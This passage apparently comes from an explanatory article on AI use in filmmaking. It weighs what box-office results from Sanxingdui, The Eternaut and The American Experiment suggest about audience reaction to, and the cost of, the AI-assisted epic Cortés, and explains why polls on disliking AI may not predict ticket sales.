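It is hard to know how much AI contributed to the failure. The story, the marketing or competing films might have kept people away, and there is no version made without AI for comparison. Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*, contrasts the film with a $200 animated film that became a hit in China, so a tiny budget does not necessarily put audiences off. Ganglani suggests that Chinese viewers may accept AI in microdramas, very short series usually watched on phones, perhaps because they are more forgiving of something that costs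 little and lasts a few minutes.

*The Eternaut* had the opposite result. Sarandos called it a very big hit, but its success is weak evidence about AI, because one scene of a collapsing building is unlikely to explain why people watched a whole series. Netflix has used AI in roughly 300 titles. With a list of them, a researcher could make a better comparison by matching them with similar titles made without AI and checking whether viewers stopped watching sooner. Netflix has published viewing figures for individual titles but no such comparison.

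*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the AI-generated film with a cameo by Grimes, opened too recently to add much.

#### Why dislike may not predict ticket sales

A distributor can't tell from a poll that counts objections to AI how many customers a film will lose. People can object to AI in general and still see a film because they like the star or their friends are going, and many who object would never have bought a ticket anyway. Suppose 100,000 people plan to see an epic, and 36% of them say that AI puts them off. The film loses 36,000 customers if they all stay at home, but 6,000 if only one in six does.

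Polls can also understate how much audiences will object to AI. Someone may tell a pollster that AI makes no difference and then find the faces in a trailer unpleasant. A small group that feels strongly can damage a film's reputation before most people have heard of it.

### The closest comparisons with *Cortés*

*The Eternaut* is a better guide than *Sanxingdui* to how audiences might react to *Cortés*, because it is a live-action story with a known star, Ricardo Darín, one of Argentina's best-known actors. But Netflix told investors about the AI only after the series had become a hit, while newspapers introduced *Cortés* to the public as an AI film. If the AI label puts people off, *Cortés* will face a problem that *The Eternaut* mostly avoided.

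*The American Experiment* is the better guide to cost because its makers used AI for 17 minutes of historical scenes, a more useful sample than one collapse scene. But a documentary can get by with brief reconstructions between interviews, while an epic has to keep Tenochtitlan convincing as actors move through it and the camera returns to the same streets. That leaves more for people to correct. The effects company's account of 15 artists is a warning about that work, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Netflix, because AI can halve the cost of suitable shots and save nothing on difficult ones.

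The employment studies apply least to *Cortés*. They mostly describe American workers, and the film is a Paris-based production that might not exist without AI. By contrast, a studio that uses AI for an epic it would otherwise have made conventionally hires fewer set builders.
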